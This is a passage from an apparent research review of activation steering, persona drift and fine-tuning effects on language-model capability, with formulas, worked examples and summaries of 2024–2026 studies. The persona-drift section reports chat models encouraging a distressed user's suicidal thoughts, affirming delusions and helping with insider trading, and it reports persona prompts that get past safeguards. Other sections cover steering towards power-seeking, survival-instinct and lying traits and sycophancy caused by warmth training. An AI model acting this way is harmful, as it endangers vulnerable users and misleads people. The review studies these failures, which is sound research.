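Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. The steering strength α sets the size of the change, so researchers can increase it gradually and see when performance starts to fall. Fine-tuning has no equivalent setting, because each further training step can also change the direction in which the model moves. Steering is therefore the cleanest test of claim 2, that capability loss is negligible below some distance and grows fast above it.

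### How steering works

A language model processes text in layers. At every layer it has an activation vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, for each token. Suppose a developer wants a more joyful model. The most common recipe has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of texts, one joyful and one neutral or gloomy.
2. Run the model on both sets and record its activations at one layer.
3. Average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other, which gives the steering vector v = μ₊ − μ₋.
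4. While the model answers a new prompt, replace each activation h at that layer with h + αv.

The subtraction removes much of what the two sets share, such as ordinary grammar, and leaves the direction in which they differ. A positive α induces the trait and a negative α suppresses it. At α = 1, each activation moves by the average difference between the two sets.

### What the theory predicts

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) work out the effect of α in a simplified model that turns each prompt into one vector and that vector directly into next-token probabilities. They assume that the model has learned its training data perfectly, and that each token belongs to a single concept and is more likely after a prompt about that concept.

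For each token z, let M(z) be its average log probability after the joyful prompts minus its average log probability after the others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the token's log-odds. Steering then changes the token's probability from p₀(z) to

p(z) = p₀(z) · exp(α · M(z)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as the best model under a KL penalty, with M(z) as the reward and α in place of 1/β.

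Suppose someone asks the model how a film was, and it can answer with one of four words: "ecstatic" (M = 3), "happy" (M = 2), "fine" (M = 0) or "sad" (M = −1). The last column gives the rise in cross-entropy, the pretraining loss, on this prompt.

| α | Ecstatic | Happy | Fine | Sad | Both joyful words | Rise in cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0 |
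| 0.1 | 1.4% | 11.0% | 60.3% | 27.3% | 12.4% | 0.004 |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 22.8% | 56.0% | 17.0% | 27.0% | 0.11 |
| 1 | 12.7% | 42.2% | 38.1% | 7.0% | 54.9% | 0.55 |
| 2 | 42.1% | 51.2% | 6.3% | 0.4% | 93.3% | 2.44 |
| 5 | 94.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 10.90 |

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most tokens become more likely and then less likely as the steering strength α grows. "Happy", for example, peaks near α = 1.6 and then loses probability to "ecstatic". A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities, and that average rises with α. The exceptions are the tokens with the highest M, which keep rising, and those with the lowest M, which fall from the start. Tokens outside the target concept peak earlier than tokens inside it.

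The total probability of the target concept behaves more simply, rising along an S-shaped, or sigmoid, curve. Any other concept that contains neither the highest nor the lowest M ends up with a probability of zero. (Taimeskhanov and colleagues write at one point that such concepts return to their unsteered probability, but their formula gives zero.)

Their result on cross-entropy bears most directly on claim 2. For small α,

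rise in cross-entropy ≈ ½ · V · α²,

where V is the variance of M(z) over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over prompts. In the film example V is 0.74, so the formula predicts a rise of 0.0037 nats at α = 0.1, close to the true 0.0039. At α = 1 it predicts 0.37 nats, and the true figure is 0.55.

The formula has no linear term in α because a perfectly trained model is at a minimum of its loss, where the slope is zero and a push in any direction raises the loss. A real model is not exactly at the minimum, so a tiny push in the right direction could lower its loss slightly.

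### Cost without a threshold

By this formula, steering with any nonzero α raises cross-entropy, and halving α cuts the increase to a quarter. In the film example, keeping the increase within 0.01 nats limits α to about 0.16, and keeping it within 0.04 nats limits α to about 0.33.

The curve is flat near zero because a small α barely moves the model. Assuming perfect training, the rise in cross-entropy is exactly the forward KL from the original model, averaged over the training prompts. Plotted against KL instead of α, the loss is therefore a straight line that starts at zero, with no flat range.

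Benchmark accuracy can stay flat and then drop even though steering has been changing the model's answer probabilities all along. If a model gives the right answer a probability of 90% and the only alternative 10%, steering can shift almost 40 percentage points from the right answer to the alternative before the most likely answer changes.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest that steering has a "sweet spot", a range of α in which the model favours the target words but has not yet collapsed onto a few tokens. This range exists because, for a small push, the benefit grows in proportion to α while the penalty grows with α². In the film example, α = 0.1 makes joyful words 2.4 percentage points more likely, with a penalty of 0.004 nats. At α = 1, they become 45 points more likely, which is about 19 times the gain, but the penalty is about 140 times as large.

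Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing the steering strength α by first ruling out values at which the output plainly degenerates. The developer then picks the α that makes the concept most frequent without raising cross-entropy beyond a set limit. This compromise depends on the chosen limit and varies between prompts, since each token's peak depends on the prompt.

### Very strong steering

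In the simplified model, the loss keeps growing with α. Real transformers behave differently because their normalisation layers rescale each activation vector to a roughly standard length. As α grows, αv becomes much larger than the original activation, so the rescaled vector points almost exactly in the direction of v.

For example, suppose two prompts have activations (3, 4) and (0, 5), and v is (1, 0). Scaled to length 1, the activations are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) before steering, and (0.96, 0.29) and (0.89, 0.45) at α = 10. At α = 100, both are within 0.05 of (1, 0). Later layers cannot restore the difference, because they receive rescaled activations and add only a limited amount to them.

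Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that as steering strength grows without bound, the model's next-token probabilities become the same for every prompt. Its cross-entropy therefore stops rising, and a flat loss curve at such strengths means that little of the model's ability is in use.

### Tests on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 8B. The others were versions of GPT-2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 2 and Mistral. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil, lying and mathematics, usually with 500 texts in each set, and measured cross-entropy on a million tokens of web text.

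As predicted, cross-entropy loss in every model formed a U around α = 0 and levelled off when α was large in either direction. The probabilities of individual tokens mostly rose and fell as expected, and at α = 200 the most likely next tokens when steering with "evil" included "murderous" and "terror". When the researchers steered an early layer, fewer of the dominant tokens were related to the concept.

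The sigmoid prediction was less reliable, and the researchers describe it as "more often true than false". To measure how often a concept appeared, they sampled 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had Gemma 3 12B judge them. The curves were messier for lying than for joy, and punctuation sometimes dominated the output before the concept did. In Gemma 3 1B, "evil" seemed to appear too early because the judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil.

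The judge also accepted any word linked to the concept, even in a sentence that made no sense. A high concept score at large α therefore doesn't mean the model is still writing usable text.

### When answers fall apart

Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) measured the breakdown in Qwen3.5-27B in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on insecure code, ran both versions on the same prompts and used the average difference in activations as the steering vector. They added it at each of the first 16 layers and had GPT-4o-mini score the coherence of 313 answers from 0 to 100, counting scores above 50 as coherent.

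| α | Coherent answers out of 313 | Mean coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313 | 94.05 |
| 3 | 63 | 26.43 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.30 |

One answer at α = 3 began by repeating the same formatting marker four times. These results look more like a sudden drop than a gradual decline, but Cao and colleagues caution that they do not establish a phase transition. The pass mark of 50 also hides any decline in answers that still score above it.

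Long answers can collapse steeply even when the chance of failure per token rises smoothly with the steering strength α. Suppose each token has a probability of 0.0005 · α² of permanently derailing the text. A 200-token answer then avoids derailment 90% of the time at α = 1, 41% at α = 3 and 8% at α = 5. A one-token answer still avoids it almost 99% of the time at α = 5. A steep collapse therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model has crossed a boundary, and tests that use short answers could miss the collapse entirely.

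Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, found that standard tests do miss it. They steered Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, both instruction-tuned, towards and away from six traits, including evil, humour and helplessness. GPT-4.1-mini scored the coherence of the answers, and the researchers compared its scores with three common measures:

- MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths where the text had already disintegrated. Hallucination was the exception.
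- Perplexity, which measures how improbable the unsteered model finds the text, had no clear relationship with coherence. In Llama it roughly followed the collapse, but in Qwen it rose by similar amounts in both directions, although coherence did not fall equally.
- IFEval scores for following instructions fell modestly, but only after coherence had begun to collapse.

MMLU answers can be as short as a single letter, which probably explains part of the MMLU result. Perplexity can mislead for a different reason, which is that repetitive text is easy for a model to predict and so gets a low perplexity.

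The damage does sometimes show up in MMLU scores. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw scores fall as they steered models towards "evil", but they steered every token of the prompt, while Izawa and colleagues steered the tokens of the response. A test of steering therefore needs long answers, read by a judge, as well as short ones.

Izawa and colleagues also found that coherence collapsed at a lower steering strength, and more steeply, when they pushed the models towards extreme personas than when they pushed them back towards neutral behaviour. They attribute this to the unusual text that an extreme persona requires.

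The theory is compatible with this difference. The α² term is the same for a positive and a negative push, so the penalties should be nearly equal when α is close to zero and can differ more when α is larger in either direction. In the film example, the penalty is 0.0039 nats at α = 0.1 and 0.0036 at α = −0.1. It rises to 0.55 at α = 1, where rare words become common, but only to 0.27 at α = −1, where they become rarer still.

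Measurements of collapse also need an unsteered baseline, because some models produce poor text even without steering. In *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B continue a Joseph Conrad story indefinitely from its own output for an art installation. A judge classed 65% of the passages written with ordinary steering as degenerate, compared with 50% of those written without steering. Steering therefore accounted for at most 15 percentage points, and much of the rest was the story drifting away from Conrad's plot and characters.

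### Leaving the region the model knows

A popular explanation for the collapse is that strong steering produces activations the model never encountered in training. Activations from ordinary text may lie close to a thin, curved region of activation space, which researchers call a manifold. Steering moves activations in a straight line, which can take them off the manifold because it curves. The later layers were trained on activations near the manifold, so they may process distant ones incorrectly.

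Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, turn this idea into a formula. They define a "validity" D that is highest where the line of steering meets the manifold and decays on either side. For positive α it is

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₊)² / L)^(−p),

where α₊ is the meeting point, L sets how far the model can go before validity drops much, and p sets how fast it then drops. With α₊ = 0, L = 4 and p = 1, validity is 0.94 at α = 0.5, 0.8 at α = 1, 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.2 at α = 4. This account also has no sharp edge, since validity starts to fall as soon as the activation moves away from α₊.

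Xu and colleagues tested the formula on questions with two prepared answers, one showing a trait and one not. They measured the model's preference between the two answers and its "utility", a measure based on their combined probability. Under the formula, preference should depend on both validity and the push along the trait's direction, while utility should depend only on validity.

They tested instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Preference changed almost linearly on a log-odds scale for small pushes, as Bigelow and colleagues had found, then levelled off as the pushes grew. Utility peaked when the push was near zero and declined as it grew in either direction. The formula fitted every utility curve with an R² of at least 0.96 and most preference curves with an R² above 0.95.

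The good fits are weaker evidence for the manifold than they seem. The main experiments did not measure any activation's distance from a manifold. The formula assumes that distance, and its effect is inferred from the curves. The formula has up to eight adjustable constants for each utility curve, so it could fit most smooth humps whatever caused them. Utility is measured by the combined probability of two prepared answers, so it also falls when the model expresses the same thing in different words.

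Xu and colleagues also trained LoRA updates and direct edits to one layer's weights, then multiplied each finished update by a range of factors. The resulting curves had much the same shape as those for steering vectors. This gives claim 1 some support, since very different kinds of change seem to cause damage in a similar way. But each curve had its own fitted constants, so the results do not show that equal distances cause equal losses.

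### Steering with less damage

Several methods change where, when or in which direction they push the activations, and this works better than simply steering less. The damage therefore depends on more than how far the activations move.

Researchers usually add a steering vector to the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The residual stream carries facts, grammar and much else besides style. To find a different place to steer, Izawa and colleagues looked for the attention heads (small components that move information between tokens) that contributed most to each trait. In both of their main models, three heads in a single layer stood out for all six traits. In Qwen, switching off these heads together with the strongest contributors in two other layers sharply weakened the traits but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

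Steering only these heads gave a better trade-off in most cases. Izawa and colleagues calculated the average trait score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above. For humour in Qwen, this was 60.7 out of 100 when they steered the three heads and 17.8 when they steered the residual stream at the end of the layer. The heads gave the best result in 11 of 12 comparisons for Qwen and 9 of 12 for Llama. However, for harmful traits, steering the residual stream sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores less.

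Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, changed when to steer. They gave Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Their methods first check how far a token's activation already points in the desired direction. If this value, ρ, is above a boundary b, they leave the token alone. Otherwise one of the methods, which mirrors the activation across the boundary, changes ρ to

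ρ + 2α(b − ρ).

With b = 5 and α = 1, a token at 2 moves to 8, a token at 4.9 moves only to 5.1, and a token at 6 does not move. Activation capping, a method used against persona drift, also changes an activation only when it leaves a set range.

On Llama, uniform steering and the selective methods all restored honesty to between about 62 and 77 out of 100, with coherence between 87 and 89. But uniform steering lowered scores on general tests (MMLU and two tests of chat quality), while the mirror method preserved them best. Uniform steering also made the models repeat themselves more in long conversations.

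The boundary must also suit ordinary text. A second selective method, which moves the activation of every token below the boundary to a fixed target, damaged Llama's general abilities during honesty steering. The activations for many neutral prompts lay near or below the boundary, so the method also changed activations for tokens unrelated to honesty.

The direction of the push matters too. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, keep the length of the activation fixed and choose the least harmful way to reach a given alignment with the target direction. They measure the harm of moving an activation from h to x as

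(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h),

where Σ records how strongly the model's activations usually vary together along each direction. Suppose the model has two directions, with a weight of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second. One unit of movement then costs 16 times as much along the first as along the second. Ordinary distance would treat the two moves as equal.

On six benchmarks, this measure correlated with the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B more strongly than −0.9. That makes it a candidate for the distance in claim 1, at least within steering. But stronger steering tends to both raise the measure and lower accuracy, so other measures of how far the model is pushed might correlate with accuracy almost as well.

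In Gemma 2 9B, adding a steering vector in the usual way reduced performance by 10 to 20% when steering succeeded 30 to 40% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues report that their method improves accuracy by up to 20% at the same success rate and adds 0.9 to 4% overhead when running the model.

Developers can also train the steering vector instead of subtracting averages. Xu and colleagues trained theirs to strengthen a trait while keeping both prepared answers likely. On a test that scores the trait, instruction following and fluency together, out of 2, their vector scored 1.65 on Gemma, compared with 1.06 for the difference of averages. On Qwen it also scored 1.65, compared with 1.00, but an earlier training method scored 1.64.

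These results count against claim 3, that tolerance depends on the model and not on the method, because the same model can express a trait equally strongly with quite different amounts of damage under different methods. However, the better methods may have moved the models less in KL, which these comparisons did not measure.

### Why values of α do not transfer

The same steering strength may push a model much further in one experiment than in another. Cao and colleagues found this within a single model. At a strength of α = 3, their first vector, added at the first 16 layers, left only 63 of 313 answers coherent. At the same α, a vector from a copy fine-tuned on secure code left all 313 coherent, but they added it at four middle layers.

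One cause is the length of the vectors. Normalisation layers largely ignore the overall size of an activation, so the effect of a push depends on its size relative to the activation:

relative strength = α · |v| / |h|,

where the bars stand for length. If v has length 2 and a typical activation has length 20, then α = 3 is a push of 30%. If the activation has length 200, the same α and v give a push of only 3%. Activations differ in length between models and between the layers of one model, and the length of v depends on the trait and the texts behind it.

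Researchers also define α differently, so α alone is not enough to tell which model was pushed harder. Herbster and colleagues scale their vector so that α = 1 in uniform steering corresponds to the average gap between the two sets of answers along the steering direction. Taimeskhanov and colleagues went up to α = 200 with ordinary vectors and α = 2,000 with vectors scaled to a standard length.

Dividing the steering vector's length by the activation's length corrects only for differences in activation size. Two steering vectors that are each 30% as long as the activation can still differ in direction, in the number of layers and tokens they affect, and in how much they change the model's output. To test whether larger models tolerate more steering, researchers would need to induce the same trait at comparable layers, report the steering strength relative to the activation's length, and measure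 the KL divergence from the unsteered model.

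## Persona drift

A persona is the character a language model enacts, such as a polite assistant, a pirate or a grieving poet. Chat models have a default persona, usually a helpful AI assistant, which developers create in post-training. A model can drift from this default during a conversation, and further training can cause a lasting shift. Developers can also steer the persona deliberately.

Any of these changes might reduce a model's capability or only alter its character. A chatbot that starts to talk like a prophet during a long conversation about consciousness may still be able to do algebra. If it can, it has moved far from its prior (here, the distribution of the instruction-tuned model) without losing that ability. That would count against claim 1, that distance alone predicts capability loss.

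### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped the personas of three open chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) in *The Assistant Axis*. They told each model to play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and leviathan. For each role, the model answered 240 questions under each of five versions of the instructions, giving 1,200 answers. They used a judge model to remove answers in which the model did not play the role, then averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for the role.

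They then looked for the directions along which these vectors differ most. Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models the main direction ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The default persona lay almost at the end of this range, and nearer the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues therefore defined

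Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean activation over the roles.

A model's position is the projection of its activations onto this axis, and a higher value means that it is closer to its default.

The directions that separate personas explain only 19 to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects the content and syntax of the answers. A model's persona could therefore change a lot while much of its other processing stays the same.

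Much of this structure seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers ran the chat model's answers through the base version of Gemma 2 27B, they found nearly the same main directions. They also steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B using the axis from each model's chat version. Steered towards the Assistant end, the base models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious purpose. Post-training may therefore have strengthened characters that the base model could already write. In the simulations of *Retaining by Doing*, a model learned new behaviour with little loss when its prior already contained something close to it.

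### Which conversations cause drift

To study drift, Lu and colleagues had three chat models talk with users simulated by three other models. They ran 100 conversations, each up to 15 turns long, in each of four categories: coding, writing, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. All three chat models stayed near their default in coding and writing but moved well away from it in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, regardless of which model simulated the user.

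Some of the drifted answers were dangerous. In one conversation, a simulated user in distress spoke of leaving the world behind, and Llama encouraged the idea. In another, Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were not losing touch with reality.

In a larger test, the researchers opened 2,750 conversations with a role and a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. Models that began further from the default complied more often, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between distance and the rate of harmful answers. The role also mattered, since models playing a demon gave more harmful answers than models playing an angel, even though the two roles lie about equally far from the default.

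These failures are behavioural. Lu and colleagues did not test mathematics or factual knowledge in the drifted conversations, so their results don't show whether capabilities also degraded.

### Does drift build up?

Drift may accumulate with each difficult message until the model loses its default persona, or the model's position may depend mainly on the message it is answering. The table shows what each account predicts for an imaginary conversation, with the default at 8.

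| Latest message | Position if it follows the message | Change | Position if strain builds up | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 8 | – | 8 | – |
| Coding | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Distress | 2 | −6 | 6 | −2 |
| Distress | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Distress | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

If the model's position depends only on the latest message, the type of message predicts that position perfectly but is a poor predictor of the change from the previous turn. If strain accumulates over turns instead, the type of message predicts the change rather than the position.

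Lu and colleagues tested this on 15,000 user messages, using a numerical summary of each message's meaning. The latest message predicted the model's position with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, but the change from the previous turn with an R² of only 0.10. This fits the account in which the model's position depends on the latest message. However, a simulated user wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so a late message may also reflect everything before it, and the test can't fully separate the two effects.

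Drift can also reverse within a conversation. In one example, Qwen began by playing an information broker who helped with insider trading. After several requests for ordinary explanations, its activations returned to their normal range. When the user then asked about getting a fake passport, Qwen refused in half the attempts, even though it had consistently answered the earlier unethical questions.

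In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the conversation history from that of the latest message. They copied the state of real coding sessions at various points and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of equal length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual assistant manner.

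On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real text than after the filler. History therefore matters, but its effect appeared early. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.68 points lower after the real text following a single step. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed almost no gap at step 5 but the same 0.68-point gap by step 25, while Claude Opus 4.1 never drifted clearly. Across 57 sessions, the gap was present at the first checkpoint and then shrank slightly. Text from unrelated sessions had about the same effect, so the cause seems to be the kind of text rather than the events of one session.

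The overall size of the effect is uncertain. The average gap across sessions ranged from −0.12 to +0.17 depending on which of five judge models did the scoring, but the judges agreed on which models drifted more.

These results complicate the finding that coding keeps a model near its default. Lu and colleagues measured activations while the model answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues asked personal questions afterwards. The axis may also not capture all of the change. When Ding and colleagues steered Qwen 3 32B back towards the Assistant end, its position on the axis recovered, but the judge's score fell by 0.24 points.

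The drifted models showed little sign of lost capability. Their scores on five factual questions, such as 7 times 8, did not change in 21 of 22 models, and the exception was due to missing answers. But questions this easy would detect only a severe loss. In a harder test, Claude Sonnet 5 had to produce output in exact formats after real sessions, and it passed 82.1% of the time. Nearly all the failures were correct outputs with extra formatting marks around them. A short exchange that reminded the model of its role raised the pass rate to 90.2%, and an exchange with the same structure but no mention of a persona raised it to 89.4%.

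Some researchers use "persona drift" for the opposite movement, in which a model gradually stops playing a role its instructions assigned. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an experiment in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its role within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suggested cause is that the model pays less attention to the original instructions as the conversation grows. Some models eventually return to their default way of answering.

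### Holding a model near its default

Lu and colleagues reduced drift with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. At each chosen layer, it replaces the activation h with

h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0),

where v is the axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position and τ is the minimum. If the position is already at or above τ, the second term is zero and nothing changes. If it is below, the formula adds just enough of v to bring it up to τ.

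For example, let v = (1, 0) and τ = 5. An activation of (6, 7) stays the same, and (2, 7) becomes (5, 7). The second number, which stands for everything unrelated to the axis, never changes. Ordinary steering would shift both (6, 7) and (2, 7).

The researchers tried different thresholds and groups of layers in Qwen and Llama. The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to get around the model's safeguards, with no overall loss on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence.

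A model can therefore be held near its default with little loss of capability, at least on tasks that suit the default persona. Fiction or role-play, where a user wants the model to leave its default, would be a harder test. The researchers chose the settings using the same kinds of test that they report, so the trade-off may look somewhat better than it would on new tests. The evidence for conversations that drift on their own is limited to a few replayed examples, in which the capped models did not encourage delusions or isolation, and Llama treated a user's suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress.

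Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in their role-playing data and report that the average default answer lies near this value. But default answers should score higher on the axis than most role-playing answers, so they presumably count the percentile down from the Assistant end. If the threshold is close to the average default answer, capping also adjusts many ordinary answers, which makes the stable benchmark scores more impressive.

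Mild steering towards an undesirable persona can also leave benchmark scores nearly unchanged. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards and away from four traits, including power-seeking and a survival instinct. Accuracy on 1,710 MMLU questions stayed between 45.4% and 46.0%, compared with 45.9% without steering. Stronger steering can make a model incoherent, sometimes without lowering its MMLU score.

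### Unwanted traits from training

Further training can change a model's persona as a side effect. For example, a model that learns new facts has to make statements to which it previously assigned low probability. It may learn only the facts, or it may become more likely to make things up in general.

Researchers can track such shifts with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. Lambert explains that developers can reduce a trait by subtracting its persona vector from the trained model's activations. In preventative steering, they instead add the vector during training and remove it afterwards. Suppose the training data would push the model three units towards hallucination. If developers add those three units through the vector, training does not have to change the weights to produce them, and the tendency disappears when developers remove the vector.

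Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, compared steering Qwen2.5 7B Instruct during training with steering it afterwards. They taught the model 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. Both methods could bring hallucination back to its original level. Steering after training cut accuracy on the new facts to 37% and substantially lowered MMLU scores. Steering during training left accuracy at 79% and did not reduce MMLU scores.

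The same model therefore reached the same level of hallucination with very different losses in capability. This is some evidence against claim 3, though Chen and Arditi did not measure how far each method moved the model from its prior.

A model can change in other ways while its MMLU score stays the same. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on data that encourages hallucination, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests from HarmBench, and how strongly they still showed the trait at the highest strength.

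| Model | Harmful compliance, no steering | Harmful compliance, strength 3 | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0% |

Steering changed refusals much more than hallucination, while MMLU scores varied by no more than 2.1 points as steering strength increased. The training data itself had probably weakened the models' refusals. Without steering, Llama complied with 61% of harmful requests after training on the hallucination data but only 8% after training on data that encourages flattery. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have partly counteracted this damage. With the flattery data, steering had small effects on safety, and their direction differed between safety tests. Each result comes from a single run.

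### Does a warmer model know less?

Developers also change a model's character on purpose. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) rewrote the answers in real chats to sound warmer and fine-tuned five models on them, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o. The models' error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tasks.

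Scores on MMLU and school mathematics mostly held, though Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The gap between the warm and original models on the same factual questions grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned being sad. Missing knowledge would not depend on the user's mood, so at least part of the loss was in how the models used what they knew.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have raised error rates, Ibrahim and colleagues trained their three largest models on the same chats rewritten in a cold, direct style. These models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The researchers concluded that warmth was the likely cause of the warm models' additional errors.

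Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three smaller models on 15,870 chats, either with the original answers or with warm rewrites. They also trained the models on 4,803 warm answers to questions similar to those in their tests. The table gives the average change in score, in percentage points, on three tests that both studies used, covering misconceptions, trivia and medicine.

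| Model | Chats, original tone | Chats, warm tone | Test-like questions, warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 | −1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | −9.0 | −5.3 | −0.7 |

Training on the original answers did about as much damage as training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the mismatch between long chats and short factual questions. The original answers also came from ChatGPT, and learning another model's style can suppress a student model's reasoning. That might help explain why the DeepSeek model's score on school mathematics fell from 82% to 55% after training on the original answers.

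Both studies may be right about the models they tested. Small models may lose accuracy when trained on almost any chat data, while larger ones may lose it only when trained to be warm, and not when trained on a neutral style. Neither study tested this directly, because the cold-style control left out the smallest models and Shi and colleagues fine-tuned no large ones.

Prompts give clearer evidence that a warm persona can change scores without erasing capabilities, because they don't change the weights. Shi and colleagues found that a prompt asking for warmth lowered GPT-4o-mini's trivia score from 73.2% to 62.0%. The same prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on school mathematics from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because the prompt's detailed instructions led the model to reason more carefully.

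The small losses in the last column of the table do not prove that a model can be made warmer without losing capability. Those models were trained on questions from the same sources as many of the test questions, and on fewer than a third as many examples as the models trained on warm chats. Their character may also have changed less. Training on warm chats raised Llama's score on a test of counselling answers by 0.81 points and DeepSeek's by 0.94, while training on the test-like questions raised them by only 0.14 and 0.09.

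## Why longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

Claim 4 is that a model's tolerance changes in a regular way with its size and pretraining. Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile, though one might expect the opposite. Because small models are cheaper to run, developers now pretrain them on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Meta pretrained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter.

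*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) found that extra pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect the paper calls catastrophic overtraining.

### The first evidence

The researchers used OLMo-1B, an early relative of Olmo 3 whose developers had released checkpoints from many points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on Anthropic-HH, a set of chat answers that people had preferred, using the learning rate that worked best for it.

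After fine-tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens performed worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it had been better before. It scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval, which compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, and about 2% lower on tests of reasoning and common sense. It was roughly level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens, so the second half of pretraining had brought no net benefit.

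The effect depended on the new task. When Springer and colleagues trained the checkpoints to handle images, later checkpoints did better on image tasks but lost more of their ability with text. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline when pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, while OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500, so the comparison can't show that larger models are less fragile.

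### How the damage overtakes the improvement

To find the cause, the researchers pretrained models with 15, 30 and 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They then added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse each model became at predicting web text. In each layer, they scaled the noise to the size the weights had before pretraining, so models with the same number of parameters received the same amount of noise.

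The same noise did more damage to models that had been pretrained longer. Springer and colleagues call this progressive sensitivity. The basins described in the first section are measured with the same kind of noise, and by this measure they shrink as pretraining continues.

Longer pretraining lowers a model's loss before noise is added but increases the damage the noise does. The invented numbers below show how these opposing effects combine. They assume that doubling the noise quadruples the damage, which is true when the noise is small.

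| Pretraining tokens (billions) | Loss without noise | Damage from weak noise | Loss with weak noise | Loss with noise twice as strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.80 | 0.01 | 3.81 | 3.84 |
| 8 | 3.60 | 0.02 | 3.62 | 3.68 |
| 16 | 3.45 | 0.03 | 3.48 | 3.57 |
| 32 | 3.35 | 0.05 | 3.40 | 3.55 |
| 64 | 3.30 | 0.08 | 3.38 | 3.62 |
| 128 | 3.28 | 0.12 | 3.40 | 3.76 |

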